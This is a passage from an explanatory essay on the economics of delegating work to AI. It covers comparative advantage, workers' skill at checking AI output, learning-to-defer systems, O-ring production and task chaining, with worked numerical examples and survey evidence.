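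The AI in that timetable could do research for 24 cases in a day of supervision, which is a capability of 3. With γ at 1, both advisers still gain from using it, but Ana gains much more. She would supervise it for 44 percent of her day and produce 26 percent more. Ben would supervise it for 10 percent of his day and produce 0.3 percent more, which is less than one extra working day's output a year.

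### Timesheets and job titles

With these numbers, Ben also spends half his day on research and half on advice. The two advisers' timesheets would look the same to a manager, although one needs help with research and the other with advice.

The time a worker spends on a task is generally a poor guide to whether help with it is worthwhile, because people spend a lot of time both on what they do well and on what they struggle with. Which of the two takes more time depends on σ. If σ were 3, so that more advice could largely make up for thin research, Ana would spend two thirds of her day on advice. If σ were close to 0, so that every case needed a fixed amount of each, she would spend about 80 percent of her day on research. Research has the higher shadow price in both cases, so a firm that bought tools for whatever its staff spent most time on would meet Ana's needs if σ were close to 0, but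 would wrongly buy her tools for advice if σ were 3.

Job titles aren't enough to determine which tools are worth a worker's time either, since Ana and Ben have the same one, and neither are Ana's skills alone. Suppose she moves to a firm where advice matters four times as much as research. Her skill at advice is also four times her skill at research, so her two shadow prices become equal, and any tool for a single task now needs a capability above 2.24. A research tool with a capability of 2, which was worth her time in the old job, no longer is. Koren and colleagues conclude that neither "which workers adopt" nor "which jobs are affected" has a clear answer without specifying which worker is in which job.

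Koren and colleagues also predict that AI will spread faster in flexible work, such as software and consulting, than in rigid work, such as medicine and aviation. This makes sense for σ, because a shortage of one task does little harm when another can replace it, so the shadow prices are closer together and more kinds of tool are useful. The argument for γ is weaker. They raise γ while keeping the skill numbers fixed, but a full day's output on one task is *s*<sup>1/(γ+1)</sup>, so this also makes Ana nearly as fast at research as at advice. If her speeds stay at two to one, her shadow prices in this example do not change with γ.

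### From a little use to all day

Most AI tools produce a mix of tasks. Koren and colleagues treat each mix, and the worker's shadow prices, as directions in space. The tools of capability χ that are worth using form a cone around the direction of the shadow prices, and the angle from the cone's centre to its edge is arccos(ϱ/χ). For Ana, ϱ is 1.265. At that capability, the only mix on the borderline is two parts research to one part advice, the same ratio as her shadow prices. A tool 1 percent more capable is worth using if its mix is within 8 degrees of that direction, and the next 1 percent adds only about 3 degrees. Pure research tools become worth using at a capability of 1.41 and pure advice tools at 2.83, as in the table.

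Because the cone opens so quickly, Koren and colleagues suggest that adoption could rise suddenly when AI goes from not quite good enough to just good enough. However, a tool near the edge of the cone adds almost nothing to output, only 0.3 percent in Ben's case. If he needed two days to learn it, it would not be worth his time this year.

A worker who starts using a tool doesn't necessarily use it all day. If a tool produces equal amounts of research and advice, Ana should give it some of her time once a day of supervision yields 0.94 units of each, a capability of 1.33. Supervising it all day at that level would leave her with 6 percent less output than working alone, but supervising it for a small part of the day relieves her shortage of research. She should supervise it all day only once it yields 1.12 units of each, a capability of 1.58. Between these two thresholds, she does best by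 combining the tool's work with her own.

A tool that does only research never reaches the second threshold when σ is 1, because the job needs some advice and the tool produces none. Ana should spend less than half her day supervising it, however capable it becomes.

Once Ana has one tool, her shadow prices change, and the bar for a further tool can fall. After she adopts the research tool with a capability of 3, another research tool must beat 3 to be useful. But research is now plentiful and advice is relatively scarce, so the bar for an advice tool falls from 2.83 to 2.12. Koren and colleagues conclude that each further tool faces a higher bar because the worker's time has become more productive, which would be correct if her shadow prices stayed the same.

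### What the model leaves out

Koren and colleagues assume each worker stays in the same job. In practice, a worker whose weak task no longer holds her back might move to a job she could not have done before, and her employer might redesign the job around the tool.

They also assume that the worker wants to maximise output. Ana may not want to if working faster would bring her more cases for the same pay. She might then use the AI without telling her firm, or not use it at all. The firm may also forbid a tool that Ana would find useful, for example to keep clients' financial details confidential.

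Finally, everything the AI produces under supervision counts as good work, with no missed errors. The AI's capability also doesn't depend on who uses it, so Ana and Ben supervise it equally well. This matters for the main prediction because Ana has the most to gain from help with research, where she is slow, but she may also be slow to notice when the AI's research is wrong.

### Who uses AI for the same task

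If the model is right, people who do the same task should often differ in whether they use AI for it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, have the most detailed data on this. In four American surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for.

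About 80 percent of personal financial advisers used AI somewhere in their work. But across all occupations, the task with the highest share of people using AI for it was reading documents to gather technical information, at 61 percent. For roughly 40 percent of tasks, the share was between 20 and 50 percent. Exposure scores, which rate how much of a task or occupation AI could do or speed up, explained between 7 and 44 percent of the variation in use across tasks, depending on the score. They cannot explain variation among people doing the same task, because the score is the same for everyone who does it.

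Differences in skill are only one possible cause. Bick and colleagues' framework assumes that AI raises everyone's productivity at a given task equally and that people differ in how much effort it takes them to start. They suspect that workers make a one-time effort to learn AI for an obvious use and then find other uses. Consistent with this, experienced users use it for more tasks, and people whose jobs include a task where AI is popular are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Shadow prices can produce some of this pattern too, as Ana's lower bar for an advice tool shows. But learning easily explains another finding that shadow prices explain less well, which is that people whose workplaces lead them to use AI also use it more outside work. The survey doesn't measure how good each person is at each task, so it can't distinguish workers like Ana from workers like Ben.

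Data from Germany support comparative advantage more directly, though across occupations and not within them. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) built an index that weighs how productive AI is at a task against the cost of using it, and how productive workers are against their pay. The index accounts for almost 60 percent of the differences in AI use between occupations, while exposure alone accounts for 14 percent. Part of that improvement is built in, because the researchers inferred the costs of using AI from who was already using it. In data from 35 European countries, Henseke (2026) finds that exposure leads to more use among workers who have stronger skills and more say in how their organisation runs. The model by Koren and colleagues cannot capture how having a say matters, because its workers are always free to choose.

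Partial use is also common. Google matched a sample of conversations with its Gemini AI from April 2026 to tasks in O\*NET. In the median occupation with any recorded use, only 21 percent of the tasks passed the company's threshold, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*. Bick and colleagues find that people who use AI at work spent about as many hours a week on it in May 2026 as in November 2024, even though AI had improved greatly. One would expect this if most tools cover only some of a job's tasks, but it could also happen if the newest users are light users who pull the average down.

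*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing strong and weak workers. It uses records from 1,764 organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. Six months after their organisation adopted it, early-career workers were sending many more messages than senior ones. Under the model, one possible reason is that a beginner who is worse at everything by the same proportion has the same relative shadow prices as an expert but gives up less by supervising. If both of Ana's skills were a quarter of what they are, she would work at half the speed, and the capability she needs from any tool would halve. But the difference could also arise because early-career workers do different tasks from their seniors, and because many used chatbots before they had a job.

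## What to hand to an AI and how closely to check it

Unlike the workers in Koren and colleagues' model, Ana might miss a wrong figure in the AI's research and pass it on to a client. Her gain from delegating depends on how many such errors she catches and how long it takes to catch them. Her employer can learn little about either from how fast she does research herself.

Before AI, employers seldom needed to know how well anyone except editors, auditors and managers could check work, because most people checked their work while they did it. Delegating to an AI makes checking a separate task, and someone who is slow to draft a contract may be quick to notice a missing clause. Huang and colleagues therefore describe a worker by two numbers. Execution efficiency, β, determines how much effort she needs to do the task herself. Verification reliability, α, determines how likely she is to find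 an AI's error with a given amount of checking. Without AI, only β matters in their model.

Checking well also means accepting correct answers. A person who rejects everything catches every error but wastes all the AI's correct work, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that tests of checking measure both how well people catch errors and how well they keep correct answers. Verification reliability measures only how well they catch errors. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker never spoils a correct answer, so the model somewhat overstates the benefit of checking.

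### The worker's choice and the employer's value

The worker chooses *d*, the probability that she delegates the task, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking, both between 0 and 1. She succeeds on her own with probability *p*<sub>w</sub>, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>. If the AI makes an error, she detects it with probability φ(*s*), which rises with effort but more and more slowly. She then does the task again herself, and succeeds with probability *p*<sub>w</sub> as before. The overall probability of success is

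*P* = (1 − *d*)*p*<sub>w</sub> + *d*[*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>)φ(*s*)*p*<sub>w</sub>].

Her expected cost has the same structure. *C*<sub>w</sub> is the cost of doing the task herself, *C*<sub>a</sub> the cost of running the AI and *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*) the cost of checking:

cost = (1 − *d*)*C*<sub>w</sub> + *d*[*C*<sub>a</sub> + *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*) + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>)φ(*s*)*C*<sub>w</sub>].

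The worker and the employer both gain from success and lose from failure, but by different amounts:

worker's payoff = *b*<sub>W</sub>*P* − ℓ<sub>W</sub>(1 − *P*) − cost

employer's payoff = *b*<sub>I</sub>*P* − ℓ<sub>I</sub>(1 − *P*) − ξ × cost.

Here *b* is the benefit of success, ℓ is the loss from failure, and ξ is the weight the employer gives to the worker's costs. The worker chooses *d* and *s* to maximise her own payoff, and the employer has to accept the result. If the two payoffs were identical, access to AI could never lower the employer's, because the worker could always keep working by hand. When they differ, a choice that raises her payoff can lower the employer's.

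### Farah's choice

Suppose Farah has an execution efficiency of 0.5 and faces the parameters Huang and colleagues use in their illustrations. She succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent of the time. Doing the task herself costs her 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, checking costs her *s*, and running the AI costs nothing. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also counts 30 percent of her costs.

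If Farah does the task by hand, the payoffs are

Farah: 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0

employer: 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75.

If she delegates it and doesn't check, they are

Farah: 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1

employer: 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9.

Farah prefers to delegate because she saves 2.5 in effort and loses only 1.4 from the higher risk of failure. The employer loses more from each failure and would rather she did the task herself.

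Whether she checks depends on her verification reliability, α. If she puts effort *s* into checking, she catches an error with probability φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*). The AI makes an error 35 percent of the time, and each error she catches gives her another attempt, worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to her, where 14 is the difference between gaining 8 and losing 6. Checking therefore adds 0.35 × 8 × φ − *s*, or 2.8φ − *s*, to her payoff. The first bit of effort raises φ at a rate of 2α, so it increases her payoff only if 2.8 × 2α is more than 1. She therefore checks only if her reliability is above about 0.18.

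At a reliability of 2, her payoff is highest when *s* = (√11.2 − 1)/4 = 0.587, and she catches 70 percent of the AI's errors. Then

success = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.834

cost = 0.587 + 0.35 × 0.70 × 2.5 = 1.20

Farah: 8 × 0.834 − 6 × 0.166 − 1.20 = 4.5

employer: 14 × 0.834 − 12 × 0.166 − 0.3 × 1.20 = 9.3.

| Farah's verification reliability | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Value to Farah | Value to employer |
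|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | 0 | None | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 70% | 4.5 | 9.3 |

The employer does better than the original 6.75 only if Farah's reliability is above about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, she checks the AI's work, but not well enough to make up for its extra errors. Huang and colleagues' charts stop at a reliability of 1, so the last row describes an unusually good checker by their standards.

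The employer's loss from unchecked delegation depends heavily on ξ. If the employer counted Farah's effort in full, it would value her manual work at 7.5 − 2.5 = 5.0, barely more than the 4.9 from unchecked delegation. Nearly all of the fall from 6.75 to 4.9 comes from assuming that the effort Farah saves is worth little to her employer. That assumption is reasonable if she uses the time to go home early. If she uses it to serve more clients, as Ana might, the employer could gain overall even though more of the work is wrong.

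### Sudden switches

Farah's checking effort rises gradually from zero once her reliability passes 0.18, but other changes in the model are sudden. For any fixed checking effort, a worker's payoff is a straight-line function of *d*, so she does best by delegating either always or never. Her two abilities determine which of three workflows she uses: manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation.

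Two hypothetical workers both have a reliability of 0.1, which is too low to make checking worthwhile. The one with an execution efficiency of 0.73 works by hand and is worth 7.1 to the employer, while the one with an efficiency of 0.71 delegates everything unchecked and is worth 4.9. The switch comes at 0.72, where the effort of doing the task equals the 1.4 the worker would lose from the AI's lower accuracy. An employer who saw only the results might think the second worker had suddenly become careless.

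A worker can become less valuable to the employer by getting better at checking. Gil has an efficiency of 0.8. With a reliability of 0.35, he works by hand and the employer gets 7.2. With a reliability of 0.36, delegating and checking is slightly better for him, so he does that instead and the employer gets 7.05. A better AI can also lower the employer's payoff. If Gil's reliability is 0.1 and the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, he switches from working by hand to delegating without checking, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

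Real workers are probably less all-or-nothing about delegating. When Huang and colleagues add a small penalty that grows with the square of *d*, some workers delegate only part of the time. But with their numbers, the switch between never delegating and always delegating is still almost as abrupt. Workers who are too unreliable to check the AI's work would delegate part of the time only if their efficiency were between 0.68 and 0.72.

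### What the employer can do

If the employer can see how much a worker checks, it can pay her for checking. Huang and colleagues test a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort. With this reward, checking becomes worthwhile for Farah at a reliability of 0.14 instead of 0.18. At a reliability of 0.3, the reward raises the employer's payoff, net of what it pays her, from 6.3 to 6.6. At a reliability of 2, it makes almost no difference because she already checks a lot.

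Paying more for successful work has less even effects. Suppose the employer pays the worker one extra unit from its own benefit for each success. The worker with an efficiency of 0.71 goes back to working by hand, and the employer's payoff rises from 4.9 to 6.3. But Farah, whose reliability is 2, would have checked anyway, so the employer's payoff from her falls from 9.3 to 8.6. The bonus therefore works best if the employer can tell which workers need it, which requires knowing their verification reliability.

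Training is another remedy. Huang and colleagues find that bringing a worker up to a required standard is usually cheaper by raising verification reliability than by raising execution efficiency. However, they assume that one unit of each costs the same, and the units are arbitrary. Doubling the reliability scale could change the answer, so the comparison needs data on what training in each skill costs.

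Huang and colleagues also vary the model to see whether unchecked delegation can still harm the employer. It can when tasks differ in difficulty, when correcting an error takes less work than starting again, when the worker checks in several rounds, and when work can be partly right. A limit on the worker's time makes the harm worse, because some people who would have worked by hand no longer have time and delegate unchecked instead. All of these tests use numbers the researchers chose, so they show that the mechanism is possible under many assumptions but not how common it is.

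To show how an employer might estimate the parameters, Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician reading chest X-rays in 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases (44.7 percent) when working alone and 15 (39.5 percent) with the AI's predictions. The AI alone matched them in 14 (36.8 percent). Using the AI also cut the time per case by about a third. From these figures, they calculate that the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors and should work by hand. But the sample is small, and the estimate of the clinician's skill at checking depends on the one-case difference between the clinician using the AI and the AI alone.

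### Do people know what they are good at?

Farah and Gil know their own abilities and how often the AI is right. If Gil, whose reliability is 0.1, believed that an AI with a 65 percent success rate was right 70 percent of the time, he would delegate without checking. He would get 3.1 instead of the 3.5 he gets from working by hand, and the employer would get 4.9 instead of 7.2. Huang and colleagues find that overrating the AI makes harmful delegation more common, while underrating it reduces both the harm and the benefits. Using a different model, *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes that correcting workers' beliefs benefits firms most reliably when workers overrate the AI.

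An AI's reliability varies from case to case, so a worker needs to know more than its average success rate to delegate well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calculates that knowing where the AI is unreliable becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more reliable overall. The worker also needs to know which cases she would get right herself.

In an early test, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) found that people were poor at choosing what to hand to an AI. In 2018 the researchers gave 449 online workers 100 photographs and asked them to choose the right label for each from ten options. The image-recognition AI, which is now very old, labelled 77 percent correctly, while people working alone got 71.7 percent right. Another group knew the AI's accuracy and could hand it any photograph, but had to decide before seeing its answer.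 They got 74.0 percent right, which was not a statistically significant improvement on working alone and was worse than handing over everything.

The reverse arrangement worked much better. In a simulation, the AI gave its own answer for a photograph if its confidence was at least 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise used a person's answer. This raised accuracy to 87.0 percent. The best possible division of the photographs between them would have achieved 89.9 percent.

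Fügener and colleagues then asked why people delegated so badly. They had 453 more workers rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They advised one group to delegate any photograph rated below 4 and applied this rule automatically for another. In both groups, delegation rose from 13 percent of photographs to about 34 percent, so people were not refusing to use the AI. But accuracy rose only from 74.8 percent to 76.7 percent with advice and 77.5 percent with the automatic rule, which is about as accurate as the AI was alone.

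People's certainty ratings partly predicted their accuracy. When they were free to delegate but chose to label a photograph themselves, they were right 87 percent of the time at the highest certainty and 43 percent at the lowest. But among photographs that fewer than 70 percent of people could label correctly, average certainty had almost no relation to difficulty, so people delegated hard photographs more or less at random. In a later study, showing participants after each photograph whether they and the AI had been right changed neither their accuracy nor how often they delegated. But those participants got only about 54 percent right, so they may not have paid much attention to the photographs or the feedback.

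Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how well each participant judged their own accuracy. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each one was to be over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and everyone's answers on the other half measured their unaided ability. The smaller the gap between a participant's average confidence and their accuracy, the better their calibration. Someone who is 80 percent confident on average but right 70 percent of the time has a gap of 10 points. About 80 percent of participants were overconfident.

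The AI was more accurate than about 94 percent of people, and seeing its estimates raised people's average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.5 percent. Less able people gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained another 1.4 points. Overconfident people lost more accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right, and underconfident people lost more by following it when it was wrong. Even with the AI's help, 68 percent of participants did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

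Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI help narrowed the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. They estimate that perfect calibration would have narrowed it further, to 2.3, because weaker performers were also worse calibrated. For the 2.3 figure, they assume that better calibration causes larger gains. They randomised who saw the AI's estimates but not who was well calibrated, so some other trait could account for part of the difference in gains.

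Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a similar pattern among 227 radiologists, using the same collection of X-ray data as Huang and colleagues. The AI raised average accuracy by only 0.5 points, from 90.1 percent. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by 0.5 points more. This is weak evidence that Caplin and colleagues' finding holds in a skilled job. The result is not statistically significant in two of the three experimental designs when each is analyzed separately, or when Martin measures calibration within ten bands of confidence instead of on average.

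A delegating worker needs to know which cases she is likely to get wrong, and calibration in this sense doesn't guarantee that. Someone who is 70 percent confident about every photograph and right about 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which photographs to leave to the AI. Fügener and colleagues' participants lacked this case-by-case knowledge.

Using an AI may also make it harder for people to judge their own performance. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people scored about 3 points higher with AI help but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on self-reports,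 and confidence in an AI may be justified. According to the same review, tools designed to slow people down before they accept an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, but users liked them less.

### Letting an algorithm assign each case

If people delegate badly, an algorithm could decide for them. Fügener and colleagues' AI used one threshold for every photograph and every person. Learning-to-defer methods work out a finer rule from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to predict the answer and a rejector to decide whether to use that prediction or send the case to a person. Training requires the correct answer to each past case and the answer that the person gave.

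Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that an ideal system of this kind would follow. It sends a case *x* to the person when

Pr(person is right | *x*) ≥ max<sub>y</sub> Pr(*y* | *x*),

where the right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer *y*. Suppose the most likely diagnosis for an X-ray has a probability of 80 percent, and a radiologist is right about 85 percent of similar X-rays. The system sends her the case, even if the AI is more accurate than she is on the average X-ray.

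This rule depends only on accuracy, so it assigns each case by absolute advantage. It would send the radiologist a case on which she was one point more accurate than the AI even if she had a long queue of cases on which she was 20 points more accurate. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows a fixed penalty each time the system consults the person. If the penalty reflects the value of her time, the system sends her only the cases where she improves accuracy enough to outweigh it.

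The standard method also assumes that a person's accuracy on a given kind of case never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72 percent in the late morning. A system trained on their average accuracy would send them too many cases late in the morning and too few early on.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then declining as she handles more cases. Each case sent to her now makes her less accurate later, so the system has to save her for cases where the AI is likely to fail. Mou and colleagues instead give the system a record of whether the person's recent answers were right, which lets it respond to changes in accuracy that follow no set pattern. Both methods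 beat standard ones in tests, but the people were simulated.

Huang and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that people choose how hard to work. A radiologist might look more carefully if she knows that the system sends her only doubtful cases, or less carefully if she believes that the AI has already dealt with the difficult part. Either way, her past accuracy would be a poor guide to her accuracy under the new arrangement. Their model covers only part of this problem, because the worker in it chooses how hard to check but always succeeds at the same rate when she does the task herself.

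A system that sends cases to a person also needs a rule for how much of the AI's view to show her. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was right on only 46. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy on those 46 by 17 points. Their accuracy on the other 76 didn't change significantly, so the suggestions don't seem to have misled them. When people could instead delegate parts of a question to the AI, they were about as accurate as they were without help.

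Learning to defer is easiest to apply where a firm has many similar cases and eventually finds out the right answers, as with X-rays that experts read again. It is harder to apply to Ana's research, because each client's situation is different and the firm may not discover a poor recommendation for years, if ever. Both the firm and Ana would therefore have few confirmed answers from which to learn when she is right and when the AI is.

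## When tasks in a job depend on one another

A learning-to-defer system assigns each case separately, as Ana's timetable did with each task. This works when the result of one task doesn't affect the value of the others, but it often does. If Ana's research gets a fund's charges wrong, even clear advice will mislead the client. Tasks also depend on one another when one check can cover several of them, or when handing one over means explaining all the earlier work. In these cases, a firm that gives each task to whoever does it best can divide the whole job less well.

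### When one bad task spoils the rest

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a production function in which the qualities of tasks multiply. It takes its name from the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, a product that requires *n* tasks is worth

*Y* = *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>n</sub>,

where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the quality of task *i*. Tasks that combine in this way are quality complements. Suppose quality is the chance of doing a task without a serious error. A worker who gets each of 20 tasks right 99 percent of the time turns out a sound product 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per task, that falls to 36 percent. If the job's score were the average of its tasks, as in most of Celis and colleagues' examples, the same difference would cost only four points.

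Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker with a limited working day. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out their model. The worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. The firm can rent a machine for any task, at a cost of *r*, and the machine does that task with a fixed quality θ. If machines do *k* of the tasks, the worker has *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours for each of the others, and output is

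*Y* = θ<sup>k</sup> × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))<sup>n−k</sup>.

Automating one task therefore improves the others, because the worker has more time for them. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose Hugo works eight hours a day producing market reports, which involves four tasks. If he spends two hours on each task, each has a quality of 1 and his day's work sells for £100. Revenue is proportional to *Y*. A machine that does one task at a quality of 1 costs £50 a day. Because firms compete for workers, Hugo earns whatever revenue is left after his firm pays for the machines.

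| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Revenue | Cost of machines | Hugo's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| 1 | 2.67 | £237 | £50 | £187 |
| 2 | 4 | £400 | £100 | £300 |
| 3 | 8 | £400 | £150 | £250 |

Hugo's income triples when machines do two of his four tasks, even though they do them no better than he did. The firm still needs him because using machines for all four tasks would cost £200 and earn £100.

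The machines could even be a good deal worse than Hugo. Output rises whenever

θ > (*ah*/*n*) × (1 − *k*/*n*)<sup>(n−k)/k</sup>.

If the firm automates one of the four tasks, the machine needs only 42 percent of the quality that Hugo used to achieve. If it automates two, each machine needs 50 percent. A manager who compared Hugo with the machine on each task would reject machines at these quality levels.

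These gains are so large because the model assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If quality rose with the square root of time instead, automating one task would raise Hugo's income only to £104, and automating two would leave it at £100. The focus mechanism therefore matters most in jobs where workers have too little time for tasks that more time would improve. If a report is already as good as its readers need, Hugo can't charge more for it by spending longer on it.

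### Why a firm may automate two tasks or none

Now suppose each machine costs £145 a day. Automating one task would lower Hugo's income from £100 to £92, but automating two would raise it to £110. The first machine frees two hours, which he divides among the three remaining tasks, so he spends 2 hours 40 minutes on each. The second machine then frees 2 hours 40 minutes, which he divides between only two tasks.

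When the rent falls below £150, the firm goes straight from no machines to two. Gradual improvements in quality can cause the same jump. At a rent of £145, the firm should automate nothing until the machines' quality reaches 0.99, and then automate two tasks at once. A firm that tried out one machine at a time would reject the first, even when two together were worth renting.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks are complements, because the scores treat each task separately. Hugo, for example, gains from AI even though half of his job is exposed. Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job matters too. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. A firm has much more reason to spend the money if that is the last task that needs a person, because it then saves the whole wage. Long-haul truck drivers could therefore be at greater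 risk than management consultants, although AI can help with more of a consultant's tasks. One reader of Imas's essay inferred that people in jobs with many tasks may become steadily more valuable until, with little warning, firms find it worthwhile to automate whatever is left.

### When one check covers several tasks

Much work has to happen in a fixed order. A data scientist decides on a question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If she gives the middle three tasks to an AI, she can check its work after each one, or ask for all three at once and check only the report. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses "step" for each task in such a sequence and "chain" for a run of AI steps with a single check at the end.

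If a person does a step by hand, it takes a time *t*<sup>M</sup>. If an AI does it, the person spends a time *t*<sup>A</sup> requesting and checking each attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. She repeats this until the AI succeeds, so the step takes her *t*<sup>A</sup>/*q* on average. In a chain, she checks only the last step, but every step has to succeed:

expected time for a chain = *t*<sup>A</sup> of the last step / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … ).

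Adding a step to a chain makes failure more likely but adds no checking time per attempt. Demirer and colleagues' example has three consecutive steps, with times given here in minutes.

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three as a chain, the work takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes on average. The AI completes the whole chain only about once in four attempts, but each attempt takes just four minutes of the person's time. Step 2 should therefore go to the AI, although the person is almost twice as fast at that step alone.

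Letting the AI continue from step 1 through step 2 saves time because the person then doesn't have to do step 1 herself or check the AI's work on it, each of which takes at least 25 minutes. If only steps 2 and 3 mattered, it would be faster for the person to do step 2 and the AI to do step 3, which takes 10.4 minutes, than to chain the two steps, which takes 14.8.

This depends on the strong assumption that a four-minute check at the end reveals any mistake in step 1, even though checking step 1 directly takes 25 minutes. That is reasonable for some computer programs, which clearly work or don't, but less so for a report, where a wrong figure can look just like a right one. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains might take longer to check, but they leave this out of the model. In their example, the chain beats the separate assignment as long as each final check takes less than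 about nine minutes. The model also leaves out a larger risk, which is that the person misses the mistake altogether, as Farah often would.

### The order of the steps

Chaining also means the same steps can be worth automating in one order but not in another. Suppose a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well (each takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, with a 70 percent chance of success) and two that don't (each takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, with a 30 percent chance). If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check and the total falls to 24.2 minutes, although an exposure score would be the same for both orders.

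In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does most of the work that suits AI, such as background reading, slides and examples, in one block before class. A tutor alternates between similar work and finding out what the student has misunderstood, so she has fewer chances to delegate several steps at once.

As AI improves, the time it saves can also grow slowly and then jump. In another of their examples, the AI succeeds at an easy step with probability α and at a hard step with probability α<sup>11</sup>, where α measures the AI's general quality. The two steps have the same times as steps 3 and 2 in the table. Raising α from 0.90 to 0.92 saves only 0.1 minutes, because the person still does the hard step by hand. Raising it from 0.92 to 0.94 saves 1.9 minutes, because chaining the two steps becomes worthwhile. This resembles the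 sudden switch in Hugo's job, but here the firm reorganises to reduce checking, whereas Hugo's firm reorganises to give him more time for his remaining tasks.

### Do people already use AI on neighbouring tasks?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tasks AI could do, which ones people used it for, and what order the tasks came in. The data on use came from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model put each occupation's tasks into a plausible sequence. They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had written down the order.

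Runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business catalogue. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the tasks 1,000 times, although most runs were a single task. The researchers then compared similar tasks in different occupations. After controlling for task type or occupation family, they found that people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the one just before or after. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference. That use should also have made a difference if some occupations simply used AI for everything.

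The evidence that scattered tasks discourage AI use is more mixed. In February 2026, Demirer and colleagues reported this effect across occupations. In the October version, they no longer find a statistically significant effect in O\*NET. They do find one in the business catalogue, where AI use was about 0.3 standard deviations lower when the tasks that suit AI were one standard deviation more scattered. They think the results differ because practitioners recorded the order of tasks in the catalogue, while a language model inferred it for O\*NET. That is plausible, but the catalogue covers a narrower range of work, and they had to take its data on AI use from the most similar O\*NET tasks.

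None of these tests shows that people skip the checks between steps. A data scientist who asks Claude for an analysis, reads it carefully and then asks for a report would look the same in the data as one who asks for both at once.

### Where one job ends and another begins

So far the firm has only chosen which tasks the AI does, which Demirer and colleagues call the short run. In the long run it can also change which tasks belong to which job, and pay adjusts to the skills each job needs. In their model, a job's wage per hour is the sum of the skills that its tasks require. The cost of a job per unit of output is

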